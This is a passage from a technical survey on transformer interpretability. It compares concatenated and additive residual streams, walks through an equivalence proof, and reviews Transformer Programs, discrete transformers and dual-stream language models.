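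*RIFT* (2026) assumes instead that influence follows the single strongest path. It treats attention weights as electrical conductances and scores each token by the path of least resistance through the layers. In tests on synthetic and natural text, these scores predicted causal influence far better than the standard baselines. As Abnar and Zuidema had already warned, methods that add up all paths tend to favor early tokens in language models, because the mask lets every later position attend to early tokens, so more paths lead back to them.

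None of these scores includes the content that a head moves. Elhage and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, because heads often attend to a default token with a very small value vector when no token is relevant. *Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes a measure that uses more of the value vectors' geometry than their length. Both measures restore some of what the output blocks specify in the four-path sum.

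Directly increasing attention is a harder test of its importance. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four language models. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but two models showed no change in behavior, one showed preliminary signs of harm, and the effects in the fourth roughly canceled out. They conclude that such tokens matter through the information accumulated in their vectors. This fits the two-message example, but they confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and the tests that found no effect used distances of 40 to 90.

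*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues for using saliency methods instead of attention to rank input tokens by importance, because saliency methods were designed for that purpose. This advice is reasonable, although the saturated induction head shows that a gradient-based saliency method can also fail. Attention patterns remain useful for studying how the network moved the information.

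### The same blocks in an additive transformer

An additive transformer can have the same block structure as a concatenated one without that structure being visible. Muşat and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer, attention-only transformer on a version of their labeling task with eight item–label pairs. The model had one head per layer, embeddings for 32 tokens and 32 positions, and a residual stream of width 2,048.

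Muşat and colleagues then wrote the weights in a different basis. The stream in such a model can contain only four kinds of vector: the embeddings (X), their images under the first head's value matrix (R₁X), their images under the second head's (R₂X), and their images under both in succession (R₂R₁X). With 64 embeddings, there are 4 × 64 = 256 directions. For every pair of directions, they computed the attention score that the trained query and key matrices produce. For example, if pᵢ and pⱼ are two position embeddings, then pᵢQKᵀpⱼᵀ is the part of the first-layer score that comes from position i attending to position j.

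Each of the rewritten matrices had one dominant block:

- in the first layer, the position–position block, with large entries just below the diagonal, so that each position attends to the one before it
- in the second layer, the block that compares the current token with the token the first head copied, with large entries on the diagonal
- in the output matrix, the block for the token that the second head copied, again with large entries on the diagonal

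This is an induction head, and it uses the same blocks that Nichani and colleagues found in their trained disentangled transformers. The rewriting is only algebra and would work for any attention-only additive model without normalization. Their empirical finding is that training left little outside the three blocks, apart from some noise that they attribute to random initialization and stochastic gradient descent.

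The result weakens the case for using concatenation to inspect small models, because researchers can recover an additive model's blocks from its weights and save each head's output separately while the model runs. But Muşat and colleagues worked under favorable conditions. Their model had no MLPs or normalization, and its 256 directions fit easily into 2,048 dimensions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 10,000, the token embeddings alone could not be linearly independent. The rewritten matrices would still give every score correctly, but their entries would constrain one another. An MLP would add another problem, because its output is nonlinear and cannot be written as a fixed matrix times an embedding.

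Concatenation guarantees that layer outputs have separate coordinates at any vocabulary size. With one-hot positions, it also preserves the attention patterns. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proved that when a sequence is longer than the dimension of an attention head, infinitely many patterns can give the same head output. In a disentangled transformer, the position blocks record each pattern, so different patterns always produce different streams. They can still produce the same prediction if the output matrix does not use the position blocks.

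Separate blocks also make proofs easier. Muşat and colleagues used their finding to justify switching to a concatenated model for their theorems on training. Nichani and colleagues fixed the unused blocks of their model and analyzed a reduced version with only two small trained matrices. An additive model is harder to simplify this way because its paths share weights. Changing V₁ alters both the R₁X and R₂R₁X terms, and changing V₂ alters both the R₂X and R₂R₁X terms.

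## Whether concatenated and additive transformers compute the same functions

For attention-only transformers without layer normalization, Nichani and colleagues prove that the concatenated and additive designs can compute exactly the same functions, as long as the additive stream may be as wide as necessary. Their Theorem 3 has two parts:

- For any additive transformer, of any width d, there is a disentangled transformer with the same number of layers and heads that gives the same output on every sequence of T tokens.
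- For any disentangled transformer, there is an additive transformer with the same number of layers and heads, and with width d_L, that gives the same output on every sequence of T tokens.

Here d_L is the width of the concatenated stream after the last layer. The outputs are exactly equal at every position.

Together the two parts imply that an additive transformer gains no new functions from width beyond d_L. Any wider additive model has a disentangled equivalent, which in turn has an additive equivalent of width d_L. For an attention-only model with 10 tokens, 20 positions and two layers of one head each, d_L is 120.

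### From additive to concatenated

The proof of the first part rests on one fact: the additive stream is always a fixed linear function of the concatenated stream. Let h_ℓ be the additive stream after layer ℓ and h̃_ℓ the concatenated one. We need a matrix Z_ℓ with d rows and d_ℓ columns, which may depend on the weights but not on the input, such that

h_ℓ = h̃_ℓ Z_ℓᵀ

At the input this is easy. Set

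Z₀ = [E, P]

where E and P are the additive model's token and position embeddings. Multiplying Z₀ by the vector [e(sᵢ), e(i)] gives E e(sᵢ) + P e(i), which is the additive model's input. For a layer with m heads, extend the matrix by one block per head:

Z_ℓ = [Z_(ℓ−1), V₁Z_(ℓ−1), …, V_m Z_(ℓ−1)]

and give each head of the disentangled transformer the merged attention matrix

Ã = Z_(ℓ−1)ᵀ Q Kᵀ Z_(ℓ−1)

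Now suppose that h = h̃Zᵀ holds before some layer, leaving out the subscripts. The attention scores of each head are then the same in both models:

h Q Kᵀ hᵀ = h̃ Zᵀ Q Kᵀ Z h̃ᵀ = h̃ Ã h̃ᵀ

Equal scores give equal attention patterns R₁, …, R_m, so the additive stream after the layer is

h + R₁hV₁ᵀ + … + R_m hV_mᵀ

= h̃Zᵀ + R₁h̃(V₁Z)ᵀ + … + R_m h̃(V_m Z)ᵀ

= [h̃, R₁h̃, …, R_m h̃] [Z, V₁Z, …, V_m Z]ᵀ

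The first bracket in the last line is the new concatenated stream and the second is the new Z, so the relation holds after this layer and, by induction, at every layer. If the additive model has output matrix W, the disentangled model produces the same output with output matrix W Z_L.

The August 2024 version of the paper prints V where K belongs in the definition of Ã. With V, the scores would not match. The next lines of the proof and the paper's one-head example both use K, so the V is a misprint and does not affect the result.

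The argument requires only that both models apply the softmax and causal mask to the same scores. It uses no specific property of either, so it also covers other masks and hard attention, which puts all weight on the highest score. The basic step, which Yang and colleagues call the routing lemma, is that an attention layer can absorb any linear map directly before or after it.

The disentangled copy reproduces the additive model's confusions along with its successes. In the earlier two-token example, the additive stream held (1, 1) both where B follows A and where A follows B. The concatenated stream holds (0, 1, 1, 0) in the first case and (1, 0, 0, 1) in the second. If position has separate coordinates, the token part of Z₁ is

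1 0 1 0

0 1 0 1

and this matrix maps both vectors to (1, 1). Every later attention matrix in the copy contains Z₁ as a factor, so these matrices respond identically to the two token pairs even though the stream distinguishes them. A disentangled model with freely chosen matrices can use the difference.

For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the columns of Z₂ are the directions Muşat and colleagues used to rewrite their trained additive transformer, which is why the blocks they found matched those of a disentangled model so directly.

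### From concatenated to additive

The second part uses the padding identity. The additive model has width d_L, and its initial residual stream holds the token in the first S coordinates, the position in the next T and zeros everywhere else. In layer ℓ, each head's query matrix is the merged matrix Ã padded with zeros, and its key matrix is an identity matrix padded in the same way. The value matrix of head i copies the first d_(ℓ−1) coordinates into coordinates i·d_(ℓ−1) + 1 to (i + 1)·d_(ℓ−1), which are still zero. The output matrix is unchanged.

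The paper's value matrices also contain a misprint, using d_ℓ where d_(ℓ−1) is needed. As printed, they would place the last layer's output beyond the end of the vector.

Width d_L always suffices, but a particular model may need much less. The induction head that Nichani and colleagues construct for 10 tokens and 20 positions uses only the current token, the position, the previous token and the token that the second head copies. An additive model can store these in 10 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 50 coordinates instead of 120.

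### The cost of a separate block for every route

The concatenated width depends on S + T and on the number of layers and heads, but not on the width of the additive model it reproduces. It grows exponentially with depth. The table below uses S + T = 30. Its last column is for a different concatenated design, in which each head appends only 64 numbers.

| Layers and heads | Width if each head copies the whole stream | Width if each head appends 64 numbers |
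|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 1 head | 120 | 158 |
| 6 layers of 8 heads | about 16 million | 3,102 |
| 12 layers of 12 heads | about 7 × 10¹⁴ | 9,246 |

The narrower design can also reproduce any additive attention-only transformer exactly if that model's heads have 64 dimensions, as in many real models. Such a head reduces each vector to 64 numbers with its value matrix, averages the results, and expands the average to the full width with its output matrix. A concatenated model can append the 64 averaged numbers and use Z to expand them, by adding the head's output matrix to Z as a new block of columns. The induction then works as before.

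So the exponential growth comes from having heads copy everything, which concatenation alone does not require. The narrower design is harder to interpret, though, because an appended block holds 64 mixtures of token and position information, where the disentangled transformer has a readable list of weights on tokens and positions.

A related result suggests that the growth is hard to avoid if one fixed network has to work for every target. In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) fix all of a network's attention and value matrices and change only its input embedding. They show that a wide enough network of this kind can simulate every attention-only transformer with L layers of H heads. Their transformers have no residual connections, so every route through the network passes through exactly one head in each layer, which gives H^L routes. With two or more heads per layer,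 their construction reserves a block for every sequence of heads, and its width grows in proportion to H^L. They also prove that any such network that reproduces the target's attention patterns needs a width greater than H^(L/2), even if the target has width 1. For twelve layers of twelve heads, this lower bound is about 3 million.

This lower bound does not apply directly to disentangled transformers, because their attention matrices can change with the target. An individual additive transformer needs no more than its own width. But the bound shows how much width it can take to prepare for every combination of heads in advance.

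Liu and colleagues also find that random matrices allow exact simulation, with probability 1, at the same width as their orderly construction. So in their setting, exact simulation requires enough dimensions but not separate coordinates for each route.

### What an additive model of fixed width cannot do

In the proof of Theorem 3, the product Ã = Zᵀ Q Kᵀ Z passes through d dimensions, so its rank is at most d, or at most the head's width if the head is narrower than the stream. A freely trained merged matrix has no such restriction. This suggests that at a fixed width d, additive models can compute only some of the functions that disentangled ones can. The rank bound alone does not prove this, because the softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row of scores.

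If a head should give a score of 1 to a matching token and 0 to any other, its score matrix for two tokens, A and B, is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which has rank 2. Subtracting ½ from every entry leaves the attention unchanged and gives a rank-1 matrix with rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½). One dimension is therefore enough to encode the tokens, with A as +1 and B as −1.

One dimension is too few for three tokens. Each key is a single number, and a query can only multiply it by another number, so the highest score always goes to the largest or smallest key, and a token whose key lies in the middle can never match itself best. Two dimensions are enough, since the three tokens can be vectors at 120° to one another. In general, adding constants to the rows of an S × S identity matrix lowers its rank by at most one, so reproducing these attention patterns exactly takes S − 1 dimensions.

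Two models could still compute the same function with different attention patterns. To rule this out, we can count functions instead. A model with a vocabulary of three tokens, two positions, one layer with one head, and a single output number at position 2 has nine possible inputs.

A disentangled transformer can output the weight that position 2 gives to position 1, because the head's position block records it. The merged matrix has enough free entries to set this weight separately for each of the nine inputs, so the model can produce any nine numbers between 0 and 1. An additive model of width 1 depends on only eight numbers: three token embeddings, two position embeddings, one product of query and key weights, one value weight and one output weight. A smooth function of eight numbers cannot fill a nine-dimensional region, so the additive model can compute almost none of these functions.

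An additive model of width 5 can compute all of them. It gives each token and position its own coordinate, uses Ã as its query matrix and the identity as its key and value matrices, and outputs the coordinate for position 1, which is zero at position 2 until the head adds the weight. In this example the inclusion is strict at width 1, but an additive model can compute the same functions at width 5, which is half of d_L = 10.

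Low rank is less of an obstacle when a head only has to select the right position and the exact scores don't matter. With one-hot positions, the attention matrix of a previous-token head has rank T − 1. Yang and colleagues describe a method that needs only two dimensions at any length. If the stream includes j and j² at each position j, a head at position i can use the score

2(i − 1)j − j²

which is highest at j = i − 1 and at least 1 lower everywhere else. Multiplying the scores by a large constant then concentrates nearly all the attention on the previous position. The cost is numerical, because j² reaches a million in a sequence of 1,000 tokens.

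### MLPs, normalization and other features of real models

Theorem 3 does not cover MLPs or layer normalization, and it assumes absolute positions in the input. We can test whether it extends to another component by checking whether h = h̃Zᵀ still holds when we add that component.

An MLP adds M₂σ(M₁h) to the vector h at each position, where M₁ and M₂ are matrices and σ is a nonlinear function. If h = Zh̃ at that position, a concatenated model can compute the same hidden activations, σ(M₁Zh̃), and append them to the stream. With Z extended to [Z, M₂], the relation h = Zh̃ holds exactly for the updated vectors. The concatenated model can also reproduce bias terms, because the coordinates of the token block always add up to 1 and so provide a constant.

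The equivalence therefore extends to transformers with MLPs if the concatenated model has them too. Each MLP widens the stream by one coordinate per neuron if the model appends its hidden activations, or by d coordinates if the model appends its output. Later heads that copy the whole stream duplicate these coordinates along with all the others.

Saha and colleagues use a similar argument, for a different purpose, to show that a transformer whose heads write to separate blocks within each layer can simulate one that sums its heads, at roughly H times the width. Without MLPs, the blocks always add up to the summing transformer's residual stream. If there are MLPs, each one's first matrix adds up the blocks before the nonlinearity, and its second matrix writes the result to the first block and zeros to the rest.

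Layer normalization subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its size. The subtraction is linear, so the surrounding matrices can absorb it. The division is a problem because the concatenated vector h̃ and the additive vector Zh̃ generally have different lengths. In the earlier example where the head doubles its message, the additive stream is (3, 0) for A after A and (2, 1) for B after A, with lengths of 3 and about 2.24. The corresponding concatenated vectors, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), have equal lengths. Ordinary normalization would therefore scale the two additive vectors by different factors but the two concatenated vectors by the same factor.

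Dividing h̃ by a size computed from Zh̃ restores the relation, but this changes the architecture because the normalization step now needs its own copy of Z. Yang and colleagues recommend a similar change for transformers built by hand, placing a linear map before the normalization so that the normalization acts only on selected information. Their lemma for running two transformers side by side in one wider stream assumes that neither has layer normalization.

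With rotary embeddings, the product of Q and K in the score becomes Q Θ Kᵀ, where the rotation Θ depends on the distance between the two positions. No single merged matrix can replace this product at every distance. Under rotary embeddings, the effect of distance can depend on both tokens at once. One-hot positions with a merged matrix can't reproduce this in the first layer, because the score is then a sum of terms that each involve only two of the four variables (two tokens and two positions).

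The proof works again if the concatenated model keeps separate query and key matrices, with ZᵀQ and ZᵀK in place of Q and K. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) defines a two-layer transformer of this kind and repeats the list of rotation frequencies each time the stream doubles. It cites Nichani and colleagues for the claim that using this model "entails no loss of generality". Theorem 3 doesn't cover rotary positions, but the claim is correct for the full definition. A head can place the additive model's query and key in the first set of frequencies and leave the others at zero. The claim does not carry over to the reduced model that the paper analyzes, which fixes the value, key and output matrices and trains only one block of each layer's query matrix.

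Nichani and colleagues use square query, key and value matrices, whereas standard heads are narrower than the stream. An additive transformer with narrow heads can still be converted to a concatenated one, since a narrow head gives a merged matrix of lower rank. The reverse conversion also works if each of m heads has 1/m of the stream's width, as is usual. In an additive stream of width d_L, a head in layer ℓ then has at least (1 + 1/m)·d_(ℓ−1) dimensions, more than the d_(ℓ−1) it needs. The reverse conversion fails if the head width is fixed at a number such as 64 and the merged matrices have a higher rank than that.

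### Additive transformers that already behave like concatenated ones

Much of the theory of what transformers can compute consists of additive networks with hand-chosen weights, whose layers usually write only to empty coordinates. Yang and colleagues compare such a network to a straight-line program, in which each step sets new variables and can use all earlier ones, and no variable changes once set. A concatenated stream has the same structure. These constructions don't depend on adding one message to another, so they carry over to a concatenated model with the same components.

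Some constructions use the addition. To prove lower bounds on the time needed to run a transformer, Saha and colleagues build one with L layers of H heads in which no head changes the input coordinates. All L · H heads add their results to one shared coordinate, whose final value shows whether any head's search succeeded. The network therefore needs only one coordinate more than its input. A concatenated model would store the L · H results separately and add them in its output matrix, which gives the same answer but requires a much wider stream.

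### How later papers use the equivalence

Nichani and colleagues give Theorem 3 as their reason for studying the disentangled transformer, though in one experiment they also train an additive transformer with MLPs. Several later papers cite the theorem for the same purpose. D'Angelo and colleagues correctly limit the claim to standard transformers that use only attention layers. D'Angelo and Flammarion do the same, although their own model uses relative positions, which the theorem does not cover. The proof extends to score terms that depend only on distance, because these are the same in both models. It also extends to the distance vectors that D'Angelo and Flammarion's heads append, if the additive model adds a matching vector to its stream.

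According to Varre and colleagues, the disentangled architecture has "the same representational power as the standard formulation". This is true if the standard, additive model can have any width, but the example with three tokens shows that it is false if that width is kept small and both models have the same numbers of layers and heads. The theorem also does not apply to the simplified two-layer model in their proofs, which drops some connections and fixes some matrices.

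*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) makes the broadest use of the disentangled model, calling it "a reasonable proxy for its standard counterpart" and using it to analyze both capacity and training. For attention-only models, Theorem 3 supports this use for capacity, provided the two models may differ in width, but not for training. Two models that can compute the same functions may still learn different ones from the same data.

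## Trained models that keep variables in separate coordinates

The code-convertible models of Friedman and colleagues, and most later models that build on them, combine separate coordinates with other constraints, mainly discrete choices. A loss of accuracy could come from the separation or from the other constraints. Two language-model designs from 2026 keep ordinary soft attention and separate only two streams, which helps distinguish these causes.

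### RASP and Tracr

Friedman and colleagues reversed the idea behind RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. RASP's operations match the parts of a transformer, and a transformer can carry out any program written in it. The "select" operation compares a query at each position with the keys at all positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, and "aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions. Together they act as an attention head. Other operations act on each position separately, as an MLP does.

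*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that produces the weights of a transformer that keeps its variables in separate coordinates. The programmer knows which algorithm a compiled network runs, so researchers can use the network to check whether their interpretability methods give the right answer. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) points out that Tracr already had a disentangled residual stream.

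Neither tool can turn a trained transformer back into a program. Friedman and colleagues made this possible by restricting training to Transformer Programs, their name for transformers that correspond to programs. They took from Tracr the rule that each component writes to its own coordinates.

### How a Transformer Program attends

The one-hot gates for a head's query, key and value each act as a matrix. If the stream holds m variables with k possible values each, the gate π = (π₁, …, π_m) defines a matrix with mk rows and k columns:

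W = [π₁I, …, π_m I]ᵀ

Here I is the k × k identity matrix. Multiplying the stream by W copies the chosen block and drops all the others.

A predicate matrix then determines which queries match which keys. It has k rows and k columns, and each row contains a single 1, so every query value has exactly one matching key value. The scores are

S = (x W_Q) W_predicate (x W_K)ᵀ

where x is the stream and W_Q and W_K are the matrices for the query and key gates. A score is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In a previous-token head, both gates choose the position, and row 3 of the predicate matrix has its 1 in column 2. In the notation of the disentangled transformer, this is a merged attention matrix in which only one block is nonzero.

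The head then uses hard attention. It selects the nearest matching position, or the marker at the start of the sequence if no position matches. The copied value is therefore always one of the k possible values. This avoids losing information by averaging several positions, but it also prevents the head from counting matches. Friedman and colleagues therefore added numerical heads, which sum a number over all matching positions. The feed-forward layers are lookup tables that take two variables each. Only the final classifier keeps ordinary real-valued weights.

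### Training discrete choices by gradient descent

Gradient descent works by small changes, but a one-hot gate cannot change by a small amount. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a score for every option and use Gumbel-softmax. At each training step, this method adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a temperature and applies a softmax. If two options have scores of 1 and 0 after the noise, a temperature of 3 gives them weights of 0.58 and 0.42, so the head reads a blend of two variables. At a temperature of 0.01, the first option gets almost all the weight. Training lowers (anneals) the temperature from 3 to 0.01.

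After training, each gate and each row of a predicate matrix takes its highest-scoring option. A fixed procedure then converts every predicate into a Python function made of "if" statements. The resulting program computes exactly what the discretized network computes, so a programmer can step through the network's computation with an ordinary debugger.

The number of possible programs is large even for tiny networks. With two layers of one head each and k = 10, the first head has 2³ gate settings and 10¹⁰ possible predicate matrices. The second head has a third variable available, so it has 3³ gate settings, also with 10¹⁰ possible matrices. Together they allow about 2 × 10²² programs, though many behave identically.

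### The first results

A network of this size learned a toy version of in-context learning with perfect accuracy on held-out examples. The input alternates letters and numbers, as in a1b2b2a, and the network has to output the number that followed the last letter when it appeared earlier, in this case 1. The program extracted from the network was an induction head.

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks on seven tasks from the RASP paper, with sequences of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the two bracket-matching tasks. Per-token accuracy exceeded 99% on five tasks. It was 98.40% on "double histogram", where the network must report how many distinct tokens occur as often as the current one, and only 75.69% on "Most-Freq", where the network must list the distinct tokens in order of frequency. These figures come from the best of several network sizes and five random initializations.

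The learned programs were longer than human-written ones. RASP programs for sorting and reversing need two layers with one head each, while the best trained networks had three layers with eight heads each. One sorting program relied partly on rules of thumb, such as a head that attended to a 1 for early positions and a 4 for later ones.

A Transformer Program scored 76.1 on F1, which combines precision and recall, at finding names of people, places and organizations in news text (the CoNLL-2003 benchmark). A standard transformer scored 70.5, and labeling each word with its most common tag scored 66.2. These results do not show that the constraints improve language processing in general, because both networks were small and learned from about 14,000 sentences. The constraints may only have reduced overfitting. In text classification, Transformer Programs roughly matched standard transformers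 on three of four datasets, but on two of those three a method that ignores word order did about as well.

Transformer Programs did much worse when Friedman and colleagues raised both the vocabulary size and the maximum length to 16. Standard transformers also got worse on most tasks, but by less, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

### Why training failed on longer inputs

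Friedman and colleagues conclude that optimization is the main obstacle, because for many of these tasks they could write a perfect Transformer Program that training did not find. They examined this on the task of reversing a sequence. A short solution uses one head to find the sequence's length, a lookup table to subtract the current position from it, and a second head to copy the token from the resulting position. They set parts of this solution by hand, left one part random, and trained the rest:

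| Part left random | Accuracy per token in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None of those below | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Variables that the lookup table reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| First head's predicate matrix | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| First head's gates | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Second head's predicate matrix | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| Second head's gates | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| All of them | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |

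They read this as evidence that attention is harder to train than the lookup tables, and say that training fails if even one attention component starts at random. The first head's predicate matrix is an exception, because training found a good one in at least one run. When the gates started at random, training failed in all six runs. The disentangled transformer of Nichani and colleagues has no gates, so this difficulty comes from discrete selection, not from concatenation itself.

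Optimization may not be the only obstacle. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) gives handwritten reference programs for several tasks. The one for ranking tokens by frequency needs a lookup table whose size grows roughly as N^V, where N is the sequence length and V the vocabulary size. With N = 8 and V = 6, the table has about 260,000 entries, while a trained table with two inputs of eight values each has 64. The program for adding two n-digit numbers uses n + 2 layers. Smaller solutions may exist, but it is not clear that a network of the size Friedman and colleagues used could represent a perfect solution for frequency ranking.

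### What later versions achieved

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) keeps the concatenated stream but changes the training and the attention. It moves from softmax to sparsemax as the temperature falls. Sparsemax can give options a weight of exactly zero. Heads can blend one-to-one matching with graded scores, and numerical heads receive positional information.

Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 models of the original design on nine tasks. They measured both the accuracy per token and how often the whole answer was right. The table compares the results in percent for the seven original tasks, though the studies used somewhat different network sizes and inputs.

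| Task | Friedman and colleagues | Original design, rerun by Lai-Dang and colleagues | Adaptive version | Lee and colleagues, per token | Lee and colleagues, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.74 | 99.99 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Histogram | 100.0 | 99.94 | 99.95 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 66.78 | 91.81 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 99.98 | 99.86 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
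| Most-Freq | 75.69 | 76.44 | 80.80 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.30 | 99.69 | 99.93 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.09 | 97.98 | 98.14 | 99.35 | 95.75 |

The adaptive version's largest gain, on double histogram, comes mostly from comparing it with a weak rerun, since Friedman and colleagues had already reached 98.40%. The improvement on Most-Freq is smaller but more credible. Lai-Dang and colleagues found that the new training method alone lowered accuracy there to 73.61% and helped only when combined with the changes to attention. The clearest benefit was shorter code. The Most-Freq program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894, and a program for classifying questions shrank from 5,520 to 827. On named entities, the F1 score was 75.1, slightly below the original design's 75.8. The adaptive version still scaled poorly, with 59.35% accuracy on reversing a sequence when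 the vocabulary size and sequence length were both 16.

Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the gain on Most-Freq. Their implementation of the adaptive method averaged 64.98% per-token accuracy over five runs, compared with 81.78% for the original design. They also scored whole answers, and the earlier results look weaker by that measure, because a network that gets 83% of tokens right on Most-Freq solves only about one problem in six.

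The readable code helped the researchers find and fix an error. One histogram program had answered every sampled test correctly, but an automated search found that it gave the wrong answer for seven copies of the token 4. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly and then answered six, because no training example had required the answer seven and the classifier had no label for it. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly.

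Larger programs were harder to understand because a program can have too many steps to follow, even when separate variables make each step readable. Their programs for frequency ranking have more than 2,000 lines, with 96 heads and lookup tables. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but one program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 to a head that had counted the fours correctly. The classifier's weight for this count lowered the score of 3, the correct token, by 8.6 and the score of 4 by only 1.4. They could explain individual mistakes like this one, but they did not recover the whole algorithm.

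Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, obtained shorter programs by restricting the network further. In their Discrete Transformer, every variable in the concatenated stream is a single number. A head copies one number from one position, and a small MLP combines two numbers into a new one. After training, they test whether each head follows a simple rule, such as "copy from one position back", and search for a formula that reproduces each MLP. For the parity of the last two bits, the result simplifies to

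yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁

The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs, but 0.67 on a division task and 0.02 on a simulation of magnetic motion. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express. They say they deliberately gave up expressive power for interpretability, since combining information from many positions may require more layers as the sequence grows.

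Programs can sometimes be extracted from transformers that do not keep variables in separate coordinates. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) studies small GPT-2-style transformers, which have an additive stream. It often recovers short RASP-like programs from models that learned algorithmic and formal-language tasks well enough to handle longer inputs than they were trained on. Like the blocks that Muşat and colleagues found in their additive model, this suggests that training can produce a simple structure even when the architecture does not enforce it, at least in small models.

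### The cost of discrete choices

An addition model trained by Lee and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on discreteness. Partway through training, while its choices were still soft, the network got the entire sum right on 90.50% of problems, but the program extracted from the same weights did so on 14.16%. Separation cannot explain the difference, because both versions have the same separate coordinates. Further annealing closed part of the gap, and the run ended at 56.12%.

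Annealing also made results vary by chance between runs. With improved training examples, all five runs on double histogram exceeded 99.89% accuracy while their choices were soft. Four then lost accuracy as the temperature fell, and the final scores ranged from 32% to 100%. The transition goes better on the simpler tasks of Zhang and colleagues, where the soft network learns the task first and the discrete version catches up later in training.

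None of these studies trained the same discrete network with an additive stream, so they do not measure how much concatenation alone hurts performance. Results from language models with soft attention come closer to isolating the effect of separation, though these models separate their variables much less.

### Language models with two streams

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, gave each position two vectors of fixed width. The token stream starts as the token's embedding, and attention heads add their outputs to it. The context stream starts at zero, and MLPs add their outputs to it. The model sums the two streams to compute queries, keys, MLP inputs and the final prediction, but the values that attention copies come from the token stream alone.

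In this design, all attention layers write to one sum and all MLPs to another, whereas a concatenated stream would give each layer its own block. Most components receive the total of the two sums, so their input does not identify which stream a feature came from. A researcher could compute the same two sums in any standard transformer. The design changes the computation by preventing attention from copying an MLP's output directly.

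In six-layer models trained on grade-school teaching materials, this change raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3.5%. The paper gives the model size as both 23 million and 29 million parameters. Kerce and Fox also limited how attention heads exchange information. Allowing only a small table of head-to-head weights raised the loss by 2.5%, and isolating the heads in both attention and MLPs raised it by 7.9%. They present these figures as increases in loss over a standard transformer, but the baseline already has two streams, so the figures exclude the increase from splitting the stream.

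To test whether the streams serve different functions, Kerce and Fox removed one at a time from a trained model. The loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream. This is weak evidence of a useful division, because the token stream contains the input embeddings, and any language model would perform worse without them. In another test, they multiplied the attention scores by 16, which makes attention nearly hard. The loss rose by 16% with the table of head-to-head weights, by 20% with unrestricted mixing and by 27% with isolated attention heads. Kerce and Fox infer that the models had learned discrete algorithms. But the loss rose less with unrestricted mixing than with isolated heads, and every model in the test had two streams, so the results do not show that separation made attention more discrete.

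Their second design, in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), freezes the token stream, so the original embeddings pass through all layers unchanged. Attention and MLPs both add their outputs to the other stream, and heads copy values only from the frozen one. This removes R₂R₁X from the four paths through two layers, so a single attention weight can no longer carry two messages. Earlier copies can still influence where later heads attend, which is enough for an induction head.

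They trained four models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories:

| Model | Parameters | Loss | Increase over standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 22.2 million | 1.8114 | – |
| Frozen token stream | 21.2 million | 1.8399 | 1.6% |
| Frozen stream and isolated attention heads ("late fusion") | 18.5 million | 1.9063 | 5.2% |
| Frozen stream, isolated attention heads and isolated MLP channels | 13.4 million | 2.1019 | 16.0% |

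The frozen stream raises the loss only slightly, and most of the increase comes from isolating heads and MLP channels. Each restriction also removes parameters, so some of the increase may reflect a smaller model.

The benefits for interpretability are less certain than the drawbacks. One test measures how much a head's attention to the correct noun changes when the nouns are swapped in sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it". In the last layer, the highest score was 0.276 for the late-fusion model and 0.058 for the standard one. Kerce and Fox take a high score to mean that position remains separately observable in deep layers. However, any head that strongly prefers recent words would score highly, whether or not the model stores position separately. The best head for finding what a pronoun refers to was about equally accurate in both models, at 48.3% and 46.9%.

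They also switched off the heads that depended most on position and measured how much less the model's attention favored the correct noun. The decline was 0.158 standard deviations in the late-fusion model and 0.298 in the standard transformer. The paper's abstract compares the first figure with 0.672, the result for the most restricted model in the table, rather than with the standard transformer's result. The late-fusion model's preference was also very small before the intervention, when its average attention to the correct noun exceeded its attention to the wrong one by 0.0058. Afterward, the difference was 0.0008.

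## How gradient descent finds a causal graph in a concatenated transformer

Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent turns a simplified two-layer disentangled transformer into a general form of induction head. The first attention layer learns a hidden graph of which position depends on which, and the second layer uses this graph to estimate probabilities from the context. The proof also explains why training finds this circuit, which inspecting a trained model cannot show. Training finds it because the gradient on a first-layer attention score measures how closely the tokens at two positions are related, and a token is most closely related to the one it directly depends on.

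### The task

Each position in a sequence of length T has at most one parent, which is an earlier position. Positions without a parent are roots. The links from parents to children form a directed graph. This graph is the same for every sequence, and the network never receives it as input.

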